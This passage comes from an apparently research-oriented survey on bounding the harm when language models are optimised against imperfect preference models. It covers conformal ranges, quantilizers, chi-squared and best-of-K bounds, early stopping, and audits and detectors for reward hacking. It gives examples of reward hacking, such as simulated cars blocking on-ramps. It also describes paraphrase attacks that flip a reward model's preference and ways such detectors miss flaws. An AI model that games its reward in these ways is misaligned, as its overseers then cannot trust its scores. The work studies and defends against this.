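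If the judging rule stays the same, a developer can correct the ranges by weighting each old answer by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes this method, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. It requires the exact ratio. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), computing such probabilities for sequences is generally infeasible, except for models such as those that generate one token at a time. Chatbots usually work that way, so developers can compute the ratio for them.

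But the ratios quickly become too large to be useful. The new answer also receives a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. Suppose 99 old answers each have a weight of 1 and the new one has a weight of 12. The new answer then holds 12/111 of the total weight, or 10.8%. The old answers hold only 89.2%, so no finite range can reach 90%, and the method returns an unlimited range. A 100-token answer gets a weight of 12 if training has made each token only about 2.5% more likely.

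A developer can instead accept lower coverage. *C-GRPO* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method that uses conformal prediction, comes with a proof that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. If repeated outputs and tied scores are rare, the distance between single outputs and best-of-K winners is 0.25 for two candidates and 0.78 for 16, so a 90% guarantee falls to 65% with two candidates and 12% with 16. Actual coverage can be much higher. In the paper, a model calibrated on school mathematics kept coverage well above the guaranteed minimum even on much harder science questions, but nobody had selected those questions to exploit the model.

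*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled new inputs to estimate the possible loss of coverage. It warns that the estimate may be loose if nothing is known about the shift.

### Results with language-model judges

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine conformal methods on ratings by language models in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, aiming for ranges that contain the human rating 90% of the time. For GPT-4o mini's ratings of the consistency of summaries, one standard method gave ranges that averaged 1.15 points wide and contained the human rating 94% of the time. On solutions to school mathematics problems, the same method reached 96%, but its ranges averaged 3.53 points on a scale only 4 points wide. Another method narrowed the ranges to 1.98 points, but they contained the human rating only 79% of the time. The mathematics set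 had only about 200 examples, which may explain part of the shortfall.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) applies conformal ranges to panels of language-model judges and describes the technique as free of assumptions about the data distribution. The technique assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, but its guarantee still depends on old and new data being exchangeable.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets the judge abstain when comparing two answers. It shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the results. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 30% when A comes second, the average is 60%, which is much less certain than the first result alone. SCOPE accepts only judgements whose uncertainty is below a threshold set using human labels. For a target error of 10%, each accepted mistake in the labelled data counts as +0.9 and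 each accepted correct judgement as −0.1, and the total must be −1 or lower. If 200 labelled judgements are accepted, up to 19 can be wrong.

Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE, with a 10% target, had error rates of 9.7% to 9.9% among accepted judgements and accepted up to 2.4 times as many judgements as simpler methods under the same limit. SCOPE's guarantee is more useful than Rejectron's in one way, because it covers the error rate among accepted judgements. But each experiment split one dataset at random into calibration and test halves, which makes the halves exchangeable by design. The results therefore confirm that the method works when its exchangeability assumption holds, but they don't show what happens when a generator trains against the judge.

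### One judging rule for old and new text

Abstention and reweighted conformal prediction assume that people judge old and new inputs by the same rule. The domain-adaptation bound allows the rule to change, but its λ is small only if some candidate model fits both old and new judgements. The same-rule assumption can fail, as in a legal example from Goldwasser and colleagues, where the correct label for an image changes because the law changes between training and use.

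Preferences can change more easily than laws, and the generator can cause the change. Suppose readers like an answer that opens with a friendly compliment. Once every chatbot opens that way, they may tire of it and reject an answer they used to pick. The text hasn't changed, so no test that compares old text with new text could detect the change in preference.

The assumption also depends on which judgements the model is meant to predict. Suppose labellers pick the correct answer when answers are short, but the more confident one when answers are too long to check. As a description of what labellers pick, this is one unchanging rule. But a model trained only on short answers has no evidence of how labellers judge long ones, and the simplest candidates that fit the short answers will probably get the long ones wrong.

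If the model is instead meant to predict what labellers would pick after careful checking, a simple rule such as "prefer the correct answer" may cover both lengths. A certificate could then be right, but ordinary labellers would still pick the confident answer, so their choices couldn't confirm it.

Some new inputs raise questions on which people have no settled preference. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) describes a similar mathematical problem, which arises when new inputs lie entirely outside the old ones. The old labelling rule is then arbitrary for the new inputs, so the size of any change in the rule is undefined. For a question about cooking, a developer can avoid this problem by asking cooks. Where people have no answer yet, a certificate would depend entirely on which candidate rules the developer chose to consider.

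## Can the domain be stated as a limit on optimisation?

Every certificate for new inputs depends on an assumption about how people would judge them. A developer could instead avoid new inputs by starting from a baseline, a source of behaviour that people already accept, and limiting how far optimisation may move away from it. The baseline could be what human professionals write, or what a chatbot wrote before reinforcement learning. The domain is then an amount of optimisation, such as "best of 16 from this generator", rather than a list of trusted topics.

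### Sampling from the top of a baseline

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple version of this idea called a quantilizer. It ranks the baseline's possible actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). If q is 0.01, it picks from the best 1%, whereas an ordinary optimiser would take the single best action.

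Let p(a) be the probability that the baseline produces output a. Sampling from the top fraction multiplies the probability of each output inside it by 1/q and reduces the rest to zero. No output's new probability P(a) is therefore higher than p(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a)

Suppose the baseline's expected cost is 0.001 and q is 0.01. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most 0.1. If harmful answers cost 1 and all others cost 0, the share of harmful answers can rise from one in 1,000 to at most one in 10. It reaches one in 10 if all the baseline's harmful answers score in the top 1%.

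The proof assumes nothing about the cost except that it is never negative. Nobody has to define the cost or be able to recognise it in an answer, so it could be a harm that no labeller has thought of. But 100 times the baseline's level of that cost has to be acceptable.

No other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If a rule gave some output a probability above p(a)/q, it would break the guarantee when that output was the only harmful one. The expected score is therefore highest when the highest-scoring outputs get this maximum probability, as they do in a quantilizer.

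Best-of-K selection has a similar limit. It can select an output only if that output is among the K drawn, which has a probability of at most K × p(a), so it multiplies any expected harm by at most K. In the earlier example, best-of-16 selects the high-scoring flaw found in 1% of outputs about 15% of the time, just under the limit of 16%. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 has the same limit, but if scores are normally distributed, its picks average 1.97 standard deviations above the baseline, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16.

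*Quantilization*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. But a developer can easily build a rough version for a chatbot by sampling 1,000 answers, keeping the ten with the highest scores and picking one of those at random.

### What someone has to know about the baseline

The guarantee is useful because it requires evidence only about ordinary outputs, which people can sample and inspect before any optimisation, but it may require many of them. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one baseline answer in 1,000 is harmful, a developer needs to inspect about 3,000 random answers and find no harmful ones. For the rate to stay below one in 1,000 after selection from the top 1%, the baseline rate must be below one in 100,000, and the developer needs about 300,000 random answers, all harmless.

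Inspection covers only harms that people recognise. For other harms, the guarantee is only relative, limiting the quantilizer to at most 100 times the baseline's level, whatever that level is.

The condition that costs are never negative also matters. Suppose half of ordinary investments gain 1,000 and half lose 1,000, so an investor who picks at random breaks even. Gains can't count as negative costs, so the expected cost is 500. If a quantilizer picks from the top half and its score happens to favour the losing investments, that cost doubles, because it loses 1,000 every time. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

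The limit applies to excellent outputs too. If an excellent answer appears once in a million baseline outputs, selection from the top 1% produces it at most once in 10,000 outputs.

### Using the score's correlation with true value

The quantilizer's guarantee would be the same if the scores were random numbers. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a guarantee that gets stronger as the score gets better. They start by observing that people choose a score because it tracks what they want under some familiar pattern of behaviour. Let r be the correlation between score and true value over the baseline's outputs, assumed to be positive.

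The guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², to measure distance from the baseline. If w is an output's new probability divided by its baseline probability, χ² is the average of (w − 1)² over outputs drawn from the baseline. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and 1 if a generator stops producing half of its outputs and doubles the probability of the rest.

To derive the bound, rescale score and true value so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the baseline, and call them S and V. The combination S − rV also has a mean of 0, and its variance is 1 − 2r² + r², or 1 − r². When the generator changes, the average of S − rV changes by the baseline average of (w − 1)(S − rV). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Therefore

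gain in S − r × (gain in V) ≤ √((1 − r²)χ²)

and rearranging gives

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × [gain in S − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The table applies this bound to best-of-K selection, for which χ² is (K − 1)²/(2K − 1) if no scores are tied. It assumes normally distributed scores. Gains are in standard deviations of the baseline.

| K | χ² | Gain in score | Guaranteed gain in true value if r = 0.7 | Guaranteed gain in true value if r = 0.9 |
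|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 31.3 | 2.34 | −2.4 | −0.10 |
| 1,024 | 511 | 3.25 | −18.4 | −7.3 |

If the figure is negative, the bound no longer rules out harm, though harm may not occur. With a correlation of 0.9, a developer could promise that best-of-16 improves on the baseline on average, but not that best-of-64 does. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimisation that leaves true value below the baseline's, so a positive figure rules out reward hacking in their sense.

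Best-of-K compares answers to the same prompt, so r has to be the correlation within prompts. Landesberg measured this at 0.27 for GPT-5's scores. At that value the guarantee barely covers best-of-2 and doesn't cover best-of-3.

### Where the correlation would come from

The correlation involves only the baseline's outputs, so a developer can measure it without labels on optimised text. The developer could draw 400 baseline answers at random, ask people to rate them and compare the ratings with the scores. If the correlation is about 0.9, a sample of this size typically estimates it to within about 0.01.

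But this correlation is with ratings, and it can be higher than the correlation with true value. Suppose a rating is true value plus a liking for confident language, and the preference model's score is the rating plus some noise. If true value and the liking for confidence are independent and each have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.5, the score correlates at 0.89 with the ratings but only 0.63 with true value. The measured correlation of 0.89 would guarantee a gain of 0.63 standard deviations from best-of-16, but the correct correlation of 0.63 wouldn't guarantee any gain. Adding more raters with the same liking wouldn't reveal the difference.

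Rare disasters cause a different error. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.9 with everyday value, but one baseline answer in a million does damage worth 10,000 standard deviations of everyday value, and the score does not reflect that damage. These disasters multiply the variance of true value by about 101, so the score's correlation with true value is 0.9/√101, or about 0.09. A sample of 400 answers would almost certainly contain no disasters and would still give 0.9.

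Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a learned model should correlate with the true reward if it generalises well to new baseline outputs. This is reasonable when the labels reflect the true reward, but someone still has to establish that they do.

### Penalties for moving away

In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the original generator. The standard penalty uses KL divergence, which depends on the logarithm of w, while χ² depends on w itself. If an output's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, KL divergence increases by only about 0.08 nats, but χ² increases by about 100. A χ² penalty is therefore much larger when training raises the probability of outputs that the original generator almost never produced.

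Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in five simulated tasks. In one, a few self-driving cars helped regulate highway traffic, and their score was the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary driving, high average speed goes with short commutes. But without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while other drivers waited indefinitely. The true reward, based on commuting time, fell from −2,280 to −57,380. With the best χ² penalty, it was −1,150, close to the −930 achieved by training on the true reward.

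The chatbot task used a larger preference model as the truth. The baseline scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16, while the best KL and χ² penalties raised it above the baseline, to 16.81 and 16.94 respectively. The two penalties differ by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the five KL runs, so this is weak evidence that χ² is better for chatbots.

The strength of each penalty in these results was also chosen using the true reward, which a developer without ground truth can't do. According to the theory, the strength should be proportional to √(1 − r²), so setting it again requires knowing the correlation r.

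The bound also does not cover a generator that produces outputs the baseline never would. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation below 1, there are tasks in which the true reward could improve but no policy is guaranteed to improve it.

### The best-of-K bound

Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that in best-of-K selection, a large K makes an imperfect preference model's choices worse. Afrin and Shihab put a limit on this harm in 2026, assuming that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For a panel of judges, v describes the error that remains after averaging.

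Let e₁ to e_K be the errors on K outputs, after subtracting the average error. For any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of λ times each error. Under the assumption, each of these exponentials averages at most e^(λ²v/2). After taking averages and logarithms, we get

expected largest error ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The selected output's score can't overstate its quality by more than the largest error, so √(2v log K) also bounds the expected overstatement, apart from any constant amount by which the judges are too generous.

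The model's score for the best of the K outputs may also be too low by as much, so the expected loss of quality from selecting another output is at most 2√(2v log K). If v is 1, increasing K from 16 to 1,024 raises the limit on overstatement from 2.35 to 3.72 and the limit on lost quality from 4.71 to 7.45. Each limit rises by only 58%, although the search covers 64 times as many outputs.

Afrin and Shihab also give limits on the overstatement that hold with a chosen probability, which is the form a domain statement must take. With v = 1 and 95% confidence, the limit is 3.40 for K = 16 and 4.46 for K = 1,024.

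A developer can also fix a tolerance T for the expected loss and solve for K, which gives K ≤ e^(T²/8v). With T = 0.5 and v = 0.01, K can be as high as 22. Halving v squares this limit, so K can be as high as 518. Small errors in estimating v therefore have large effects on the limit.

Using the measured variance of the errors as v would be a mistake. Suppose a model is exactly right except on one output in 1,000, which it overrates by 1 point. The variance is about 0.001, which would limit the expected overstatement for K = 1,000 to about 0.12. But if the overrated output outscores everything else, best-of-1,000 selects it about 63% of the time, so the expected overstatement is about 0.63. For this error distribution, v must be at least 0.072, which gives a limit of about 1.

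The formula also assumes that the K outputs come from a declared distribution. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that adapt as they go, but only if the errors still average zero and have equally light tails given what the search has found so far. A generator that has learned which outputs the model overrates violates this condition.

### Stopping early

Another way to limit optimisation is to stop training before the true reward can fall. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) worked out when to stop in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes the policy a point in space and a reward function a direction. An agent earns more reward as its policy moves in that direction.

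Suppose the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the score's. A training step at an angle φ to the score's direction raises the score at cos φ times the fastest possible rate. The angle between this step and the true reward's direction could be as large as φ + θ, and the true reward falls if the angle exceeds 90 degrees. This can happen exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ, so the rule is to stop training once the score's rate of improvement drops below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the rate falls below half of its maximum.

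Training usually starts by moving straight towards higher scores. It then has to turn when it reaches the limits of what any policy can do (an agent can't take two actions at once, for example). Each turn brings training closer to the point where some plausible true reward starts to fall.

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound has a similar form. It is positive only if the gain in score divided by √χ² is greater than √(1 − r²), which equals sin θ if r = cos θ. Both rules allow optimisation only while the gain in score is large enough relative to the distance covered.

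Karwowski and colleagues tested their stopping rule on 30,400 combinations of small artificial environments and rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented this every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as any plausible true reward would fall, even though most of the others might still be rising.

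The experiments also used the correct θ, which the researchers knew because they had constructed both rewards. If a developer's θ is too small, the result can be as bad as training without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. The first method requires assumptions about how learning works, and the second requires outside evidence about quality.

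### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and co-authors argue that a limit on KL divergence fails if a preference model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the chance of an error greater than t is 1/t³, and that errors are unrelated to quality. One output in 10^18 then has an error greater than a million, and the errors above a million average 1.5 million. If a generator produces such outputs 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 1,500 points while average quality stays the same, and its KL divergence from the baseline is only about 0.03 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most about 0.26.

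A developer watching the score and the KL divergence would see the score improve hugely while the KL divergence stayed near zero. The χ² divergence would reveal the problem, because in this example it is about 10^12.

Heavy tails also invalidate the best-of-K formula. With these errors, the expected largest error grows as the cube root of K, so it is four times as large for K = 1,024 as for K = 16, instead of 1.58 times. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds because it concerns how harmful the outputs are, not how large the score's errors are.

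Heavy tails are hard to detect by sampling. A thousand baseline outputs provide little evidence about errors that occur once in a billion, and reinforcement learning may find those errors. Restricting scores to a fixed range, such as 0 to 10, removes the largest errors but makes the best outputs harder to tell apart.

### Baselines that imitate people

The baseline for a chatbot is normally a model trained to imitate human text, rather than a group of trusted people. Cohen and co-authors have warned that such a baseline may permit behaviour that nobody wants. One reason is that an imitator has to give some probability to actions it can't rule out, especially in situations its training data didn't cover.

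Suppose a careful assistant would delete a client's files without asking once in a billion situations, but the imitator would do so once in 10,000. With q at 0.01, a quantilizer based on the assistant deletes the files at most once in ten million situations, while one based on the imitator may delete them as often as once in a hundred. Both satisfy the same guarantee, but people's acceptance of the assistant doesn't extend to the imitator. The developer therefore has to inspect the imitator's own outputs, including in unfamiliar situations, where people may disagree about what is acceptable.

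### Small steps that add up

MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top half of its options ten times in a row, a given sequence of choices can become 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as under the baseline. This matters little if each choice causes harm separately, because the expected total harm can then at most double. But some harms depend on the combination, as when ten flattering emails in a row to the same person amount to manipulation, though each alone may be harmless. An agent could instead rank whole sequences and pick from the top half, which would make any sequence at most twice as likely as under the baseline, but somebody would then have to score complete sequences.

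KL limits also accumulate over the length of an answer. Even a small average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is enough for a generator to always produce an answer that the baseline would produce about twice in a billion attempts.

Small changes in individual actions can also carry an agent into unfamiliar situations. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes treatment, the score put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the baseline let patients' glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalties on changes in individual actions did not improve on the baseline's true reward of −72,600. A χ² penalty on changes in how often the policy reached each combination of situation and action raised the true reward to −47,600. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single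 prompt, but not for one that holds long conversations or uses tools.

Developers can repeat mild optimisation without noticing. Suppose a company fine-tunes its generator to imitate its own best-of-16 answers, treats the result as the new baseline, and does this three times. Each round multiplies the probability of any answer by at most 16, but the three rounds together can multiply it by up to 4,096. The limit must therefore be measured from the baseline that people originally inspected and count every later selection by score, including a developer's choice of the best of 20 training runs.

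## Which tests and signals find where a preference model breaks down?

Limiting optimisation can contain the harm from undiscovered flaws, but a tight limit gives up much of the benefit. Developers can also look for the flaws by editing a text and observing how its score changes, examining the model's internal state while it scores the text, or searching for text whose score is far too high or too low. These methods need few or no new human judgements, but with each one developers still need a reason to call a score wrong, and some reasons are much better than others.

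### Edits that shouldn't matter

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, built a statistical test of how preference models cope with edits that shouldn't matter, such as typing errors in the prompt. They start with pairs of responses that already have labels. The model's confidence in a pair is the probability it gives to the labelled winner under the Bradley–Terry formula. They then edit every pair in the same way and compute the confidence again. A model is "suitable" for that kind of edit if

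average confidence before ≤ average confidence after + m

where m is the largest drop the user will tolerate. If average confidence falls from 80% to 76%, the model is suitable when m is 5 percentage points but not when m is 3.

A small drop could be due to chance. To check, Zang and colleagues take the difference in confidence for each pair, so it doesn't matter that some pairs are harder than others. If the edit had no effect, each pair would be as likely to gain a given amount of confidence as to lose it. They therefore flip the sign of each difference at random B times and count how often the flipped data show a drop at least as large, relative to its spread, as the real one. If this happens c times, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). For example, nine times in 999 attempts gives 0.01. Ten pairs that all lose confidence are strong evidence, because the chance that ten random signs all point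 that way is 1 in 1,024.

Zang and colleagues call a model unsuitable if the p-value is low and the effect size is greater than m. But they define m as an amount of confidence, whereas their effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. An average drop of 2 points with a standard deviation of 1 has an effect size of 2, while an average drop of 10 points with a standard deviation of 50 has an effect size of 0.2. If m is 0.5, only the model with the 2-point drop is unsuitable, although the other lost five times as much confidence. To set a tolerance in percentage points, one would need to compare m with the average drop itself.

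The audit covers ten kinds of edit. Five change the prompt by adding extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, typing errors, or emphasis such as quotation marks. The other five change the responses by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text, translating it, adding Markdown formatting, or combining translation with a longer, more structured layout.

Ten independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time for a flawless model. Zang and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the drops they report. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the L p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05k/L, and reports the k smallest as drops. Suppose four of ten p-values are 0.004, 0.009, 0.014 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1.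 The first four limits are 0.005, 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02, so the procedure reports three drops. Zang and colleagues divide each limit by the estimated probability that the edit is harmless, which makes drops easier to report for groups of edits that often do harm. If that probability is one half, the limits double and the procedure reports the fourth drop too.

One study audited 26 preference models on chat questions from RM-Bench, a public set of test comparisons. It reports that 21 models failed on both prompt edits and response edits, but its detailed results show significant drops on both for 15 models, on response edits alone for seven, and on neither for four. Translation caused a significant drop in 22 models and synonyms in 20, but extra spaces around punctuation caused one in only three. Confidence held up better on mathematics and code than on chat and safety questions.

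The audit needs no new labels because it assumes that the old ones still apply after the edit. This is safe for a stray space but doubtful for translation, since someone who asks a question in English and gets two answers in a language they can't read may have little reason to prefer either. A fall in the model's confidence from 80% to 55% might therefore be correct. Zang and colleagues describe the edited responses as semantically equivalent, but in discussing the results they write that synonyms and translation alter the "semantic core". The edits that produced the most failures are therefore among those where it is least clear that the model failed.

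A useless model can also pass. If it gives 50% to every pair, no edit can lower its confidence, so the test can't find it unsuitable. Gains on some pairs can cancel losses on others, and a drop that isn't significant may still be large. If the average drop is 4 points with a standard error of 3, the test finds no significant drop, although the data are compatible with a true drop of 9 points. A domain statement needs evidence that the drop is small. The developer should calculate an upper limit on the drop, here about 9 points with 95% confidence, and claim suitability only if that limit is below m.

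Zang and colleagues also checked whether the audit predicts the results of reinforcement learning. They chose five preference models with low risk and five with high risk, and trained two generators against each, one under ordinary conditions and one with edited prompts and responses. GPT-5 compared the two generators' answers, with instructions to ignore style, format and language. The rank correlation between a model's risk and the success of the generator trained on edited text was −0.881. Choosing models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely. The comparison also measures how much the edits hurt each generator, so one that does well could still write poor answers.

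### Edits designed to reverse a preference

Fixed edits show how ordinary noise affects a model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, which tested adding warnings and reassurances to responses, also describes a more deliberate attack. The attack measures how strongly the score depends on each token, has GPT-4o rephrase the most influential ones, and repeats this until the model's preference reverses.

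One example shows how hard it is to rewrite a reply without changing which reply people prefer. Someone tells a chatbot that they feel much better when drunk, and the preferred reply gently suggests deep breathing or mindfulness instead. After the rewrite, that reply begins, "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding", and the model now ranks the other reply higher. Some people might do the same, because the new opening sounds flippant, but the experiment counts the reversal as the model's mistake.

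The paper then looks for signs of such reversals inside the model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active for any one text. For one Skywork model and a set of harmlessness comparisons, a classifier using these features distinguished paraphrased pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy. A classifier using the raw activity got 50.9%, about as good as guessing.

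This is a big improvement, but it doesn't show that the classifier would make a useful alarm. Suppose 1% of real pairs are unstable, and the classifier is wrong on 5.4% of stable pairs and 5.4% of unstable ones. Of 100,000 pairs, it would correctly flag 946 and wrongly flag 5,346, so only 15% of alarms would be right. The classifier may also have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting. Comparing rewrites that reversed the preference with rewrites that didn't would test this. The experiment also used only pairs that the model had originally ranked correctly, so its results don't cover preferences that are stable but wrong.

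Detecting a reversal was also easier than undoing it. A correction based on the same features restored the original preference in 81.3% of pairs with added warnings and reassurances, but in only 20.5% of paraphrased pairs. When a reversal is detected, a developer might do better to withhold the score than to correct it.

### Why an audit goes out of date

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures sensitivity to surface features while the preference model is still training. It uses fixed rules to strip formatting, padding or stock phrases from the preferred response, and leaves the rejected one unchanged. The sensitivity score is the average change in the gap between the two responses' scores, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. Suppose the gap is 1.0 and two edits change it to 0.7 and −0.2. The average change is 0.75. Half the edits reverse the preference, so with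 a penalty factor of 0.2 the sensitivity is 0.85. The pair counts for 0.15 of its normal weight in the next training step. No pair's weight falls below 0.1.

This method raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion.

The timing of the measurement mattered a lot. When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5%, worse than with no reweighting. They explain that at that point a model hasn't yet formed the habits the test is meant to find. For the same reason, a list of weak spots applies to only one version of a preference model, and a developer who retrains the model on new comparisons has to repeat the audit.

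Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may sometimes remove useful content and that they test only the preferred responses. A pair with no valid edit gets a sensitivity of zero, so pairs that couldn't be tested are counted as passing.

Changing one thing at a time can miss problems too. Oprea and Bâra (2026) report in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that surface features had weak effects individually but that their interactions influenced what models learned. A model might ignore length and formal tone separately, yet overrate answers that are both long and formal. Ten edits can form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all, and people would have to judge whether each combination leaves the preference unchanged.

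A model passes all these tests by not reacting to a change, so they need to be paired with changes that should affect its score. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) gives instructions for making such changes. A language model takes the lower-scoring of two responses and improves it on one named attribute until it is the better response, without altering anything else. If the preference model still ranks it lower, either the score doesn't reflect that attribute or the rewrite wasn't an improvement, and someone has to judge which.

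### How uncertain one model is

A preference model normally gives a single score without indicating how much evidence supports it. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) adds an estimate of uncertainty after training. The method applies to models trained with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

The calculation, which *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) also sets out, treats the trained weights as the centre of a normal distribution of plausible weights. The distribution's covariance is

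Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

where F measures how tightly the training data fix each weight and λ is the strength of a prior assumption that weights are close to zero. If J lists how much a text's score would change with a small change in each weight, the variance of the score is approximately JΣJᵀ.

Suppose a model has one weight for detail and one for jokes, and no training answer contained a joke. If F is 99 for detail and 0 for jokes, and λ is 1, then the variance of each weight, 1/(F + λ), is 0.01 for detail and 1 for jokes. The score of an answer with two units of detail has a variance of 4 × 0.01, so its standard deviation is 0.2. Adding two units of jokes raises the standard deviation to about 2. A developer can subtract a penalty based on this uncertainty, so that an unfamiliar answer needs a much higher score to win.

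The method can also detect some cases of reward splintering. Suppose detail and accuracy always rose together in training. The data would determine the sum of their two weights but not how much each contributes. With the same numbers as before, the standard deviation of the estimated reward is 0.28 for an answer with two units of each, and 1.4 for an answer with two units of detail and no accuracy.

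A penalty for uncertainty works less well when the data support a pattern that fails outside the range of the data. If the comparisons precisely determine how much each extra word adds to the score, the uncertainty penalty for a very long summary stays small compared with its bonus for length, even if readers find it far too long. The ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

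A model can also have low uncertainty when its labels are wrong. If a confident tone reliably misleads labellers, more comparisons will only reduce the model's uncertainty about scoring that tone highly.

According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), Bayesian preference models reduce over-optimisation in best-of-n selection and on unfamiliar inputs. Their uncertainty estimates are available before anyone selects an answer, so in principle they can prevent a bad choice as well as reveal one. How often they prevent one depends on whether uncertainty is high where errors are large. Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between uncertainty and error for ensembles.

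### Distance inside the model

Another signal is a text's position in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers the network computes before it produces a score. *InfoRM* (2024) trains a preference model to compress each response into a representation that keeps what helps predict labellers' choices and discards the rest. It then groups a generator's outputs into clusters, measures how far each cluster is from the nearest output the generator produced before reinforcement learning, and adds up the distances, weighted by cluster size. This total rises sharply when a group of unusual outputs appears.

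Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the representation of the new output, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for the original generator's outputs. If the representation has two uncorrelated dimensions, an output three standard deviations from the mean on one and four on the other has a distance of 5. Leverage in chemistry is based on the same kind of distance, but chemists measure that distance from the chemicals with known toxicity. Miao and colleagues measure it from the original generator's outputs, which labellers may never have judged.

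If those outputs are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance of D or more. In two dimensions this probability is e^(−D²/2), or about four in a million for a distance of 5. Miao and colleagues suggest flagging outputs whose probability is below a threshold such as 1%, which in two dimensions means any distance above 3.03. They measure how far reward hacking has gone by the share of outputs flagged. That share should be about 1% before training, so a rise to 20% would be a clear warning.

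In tests on four language models and 15 datasets, outputs that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay consistently far from the original generator's outputs, while normal outputs stayed close. Standard preference models did not show this pattern in these tests, so a developer can't simply add an alarm based on this distance to an existing standard model.

Compression can also hide a flaw. If labellers never checked citations, real and invented ones would have had the same effect on their choices. A representation that keeps only what predicts those choices need not distinguish the two, so a generator could start inventing citations without its outputs moving in that representation. An output can also be far from the original generator's outputs because it is better than any of them. GPT-4's labels can't fully show how often either happens, because they were based on common patterns of reward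 hacking and may miss new ones.

Both papers present their measures as a way to stop training in time. But the jump that *InfoRM* describes occurs when unusual outputs appear, so it is evidence that the measure detects a problem that has already started. Such an alarm could still come before average quality falls. Suppose 2% of outputs drop from a quality of 0.6 to 0 while the other 98% improve to 0.62. The average rises slightly, to 0.608, although the share of flagged outputs has roughly tripled. Showing that this happens in practice would require recording, over many training runs, when the alarm first sounds and when people start to rate the outputs lower. A strong association between distance and GPT-4's labels doesn't establish that the alarm comes first. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* also proposes monitoring its features during reinforcement learning, but leaves this for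 future work.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, measure how far outputs are from rated examples. They took responses rated for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and located the centre of each group in an ordinary preference model's representation. During reinforcement learning, they discarded outputs too far from every centre. The resulting generator won 62.5% of comparisons with the original, against 57.3% for standard training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of outputs at random.

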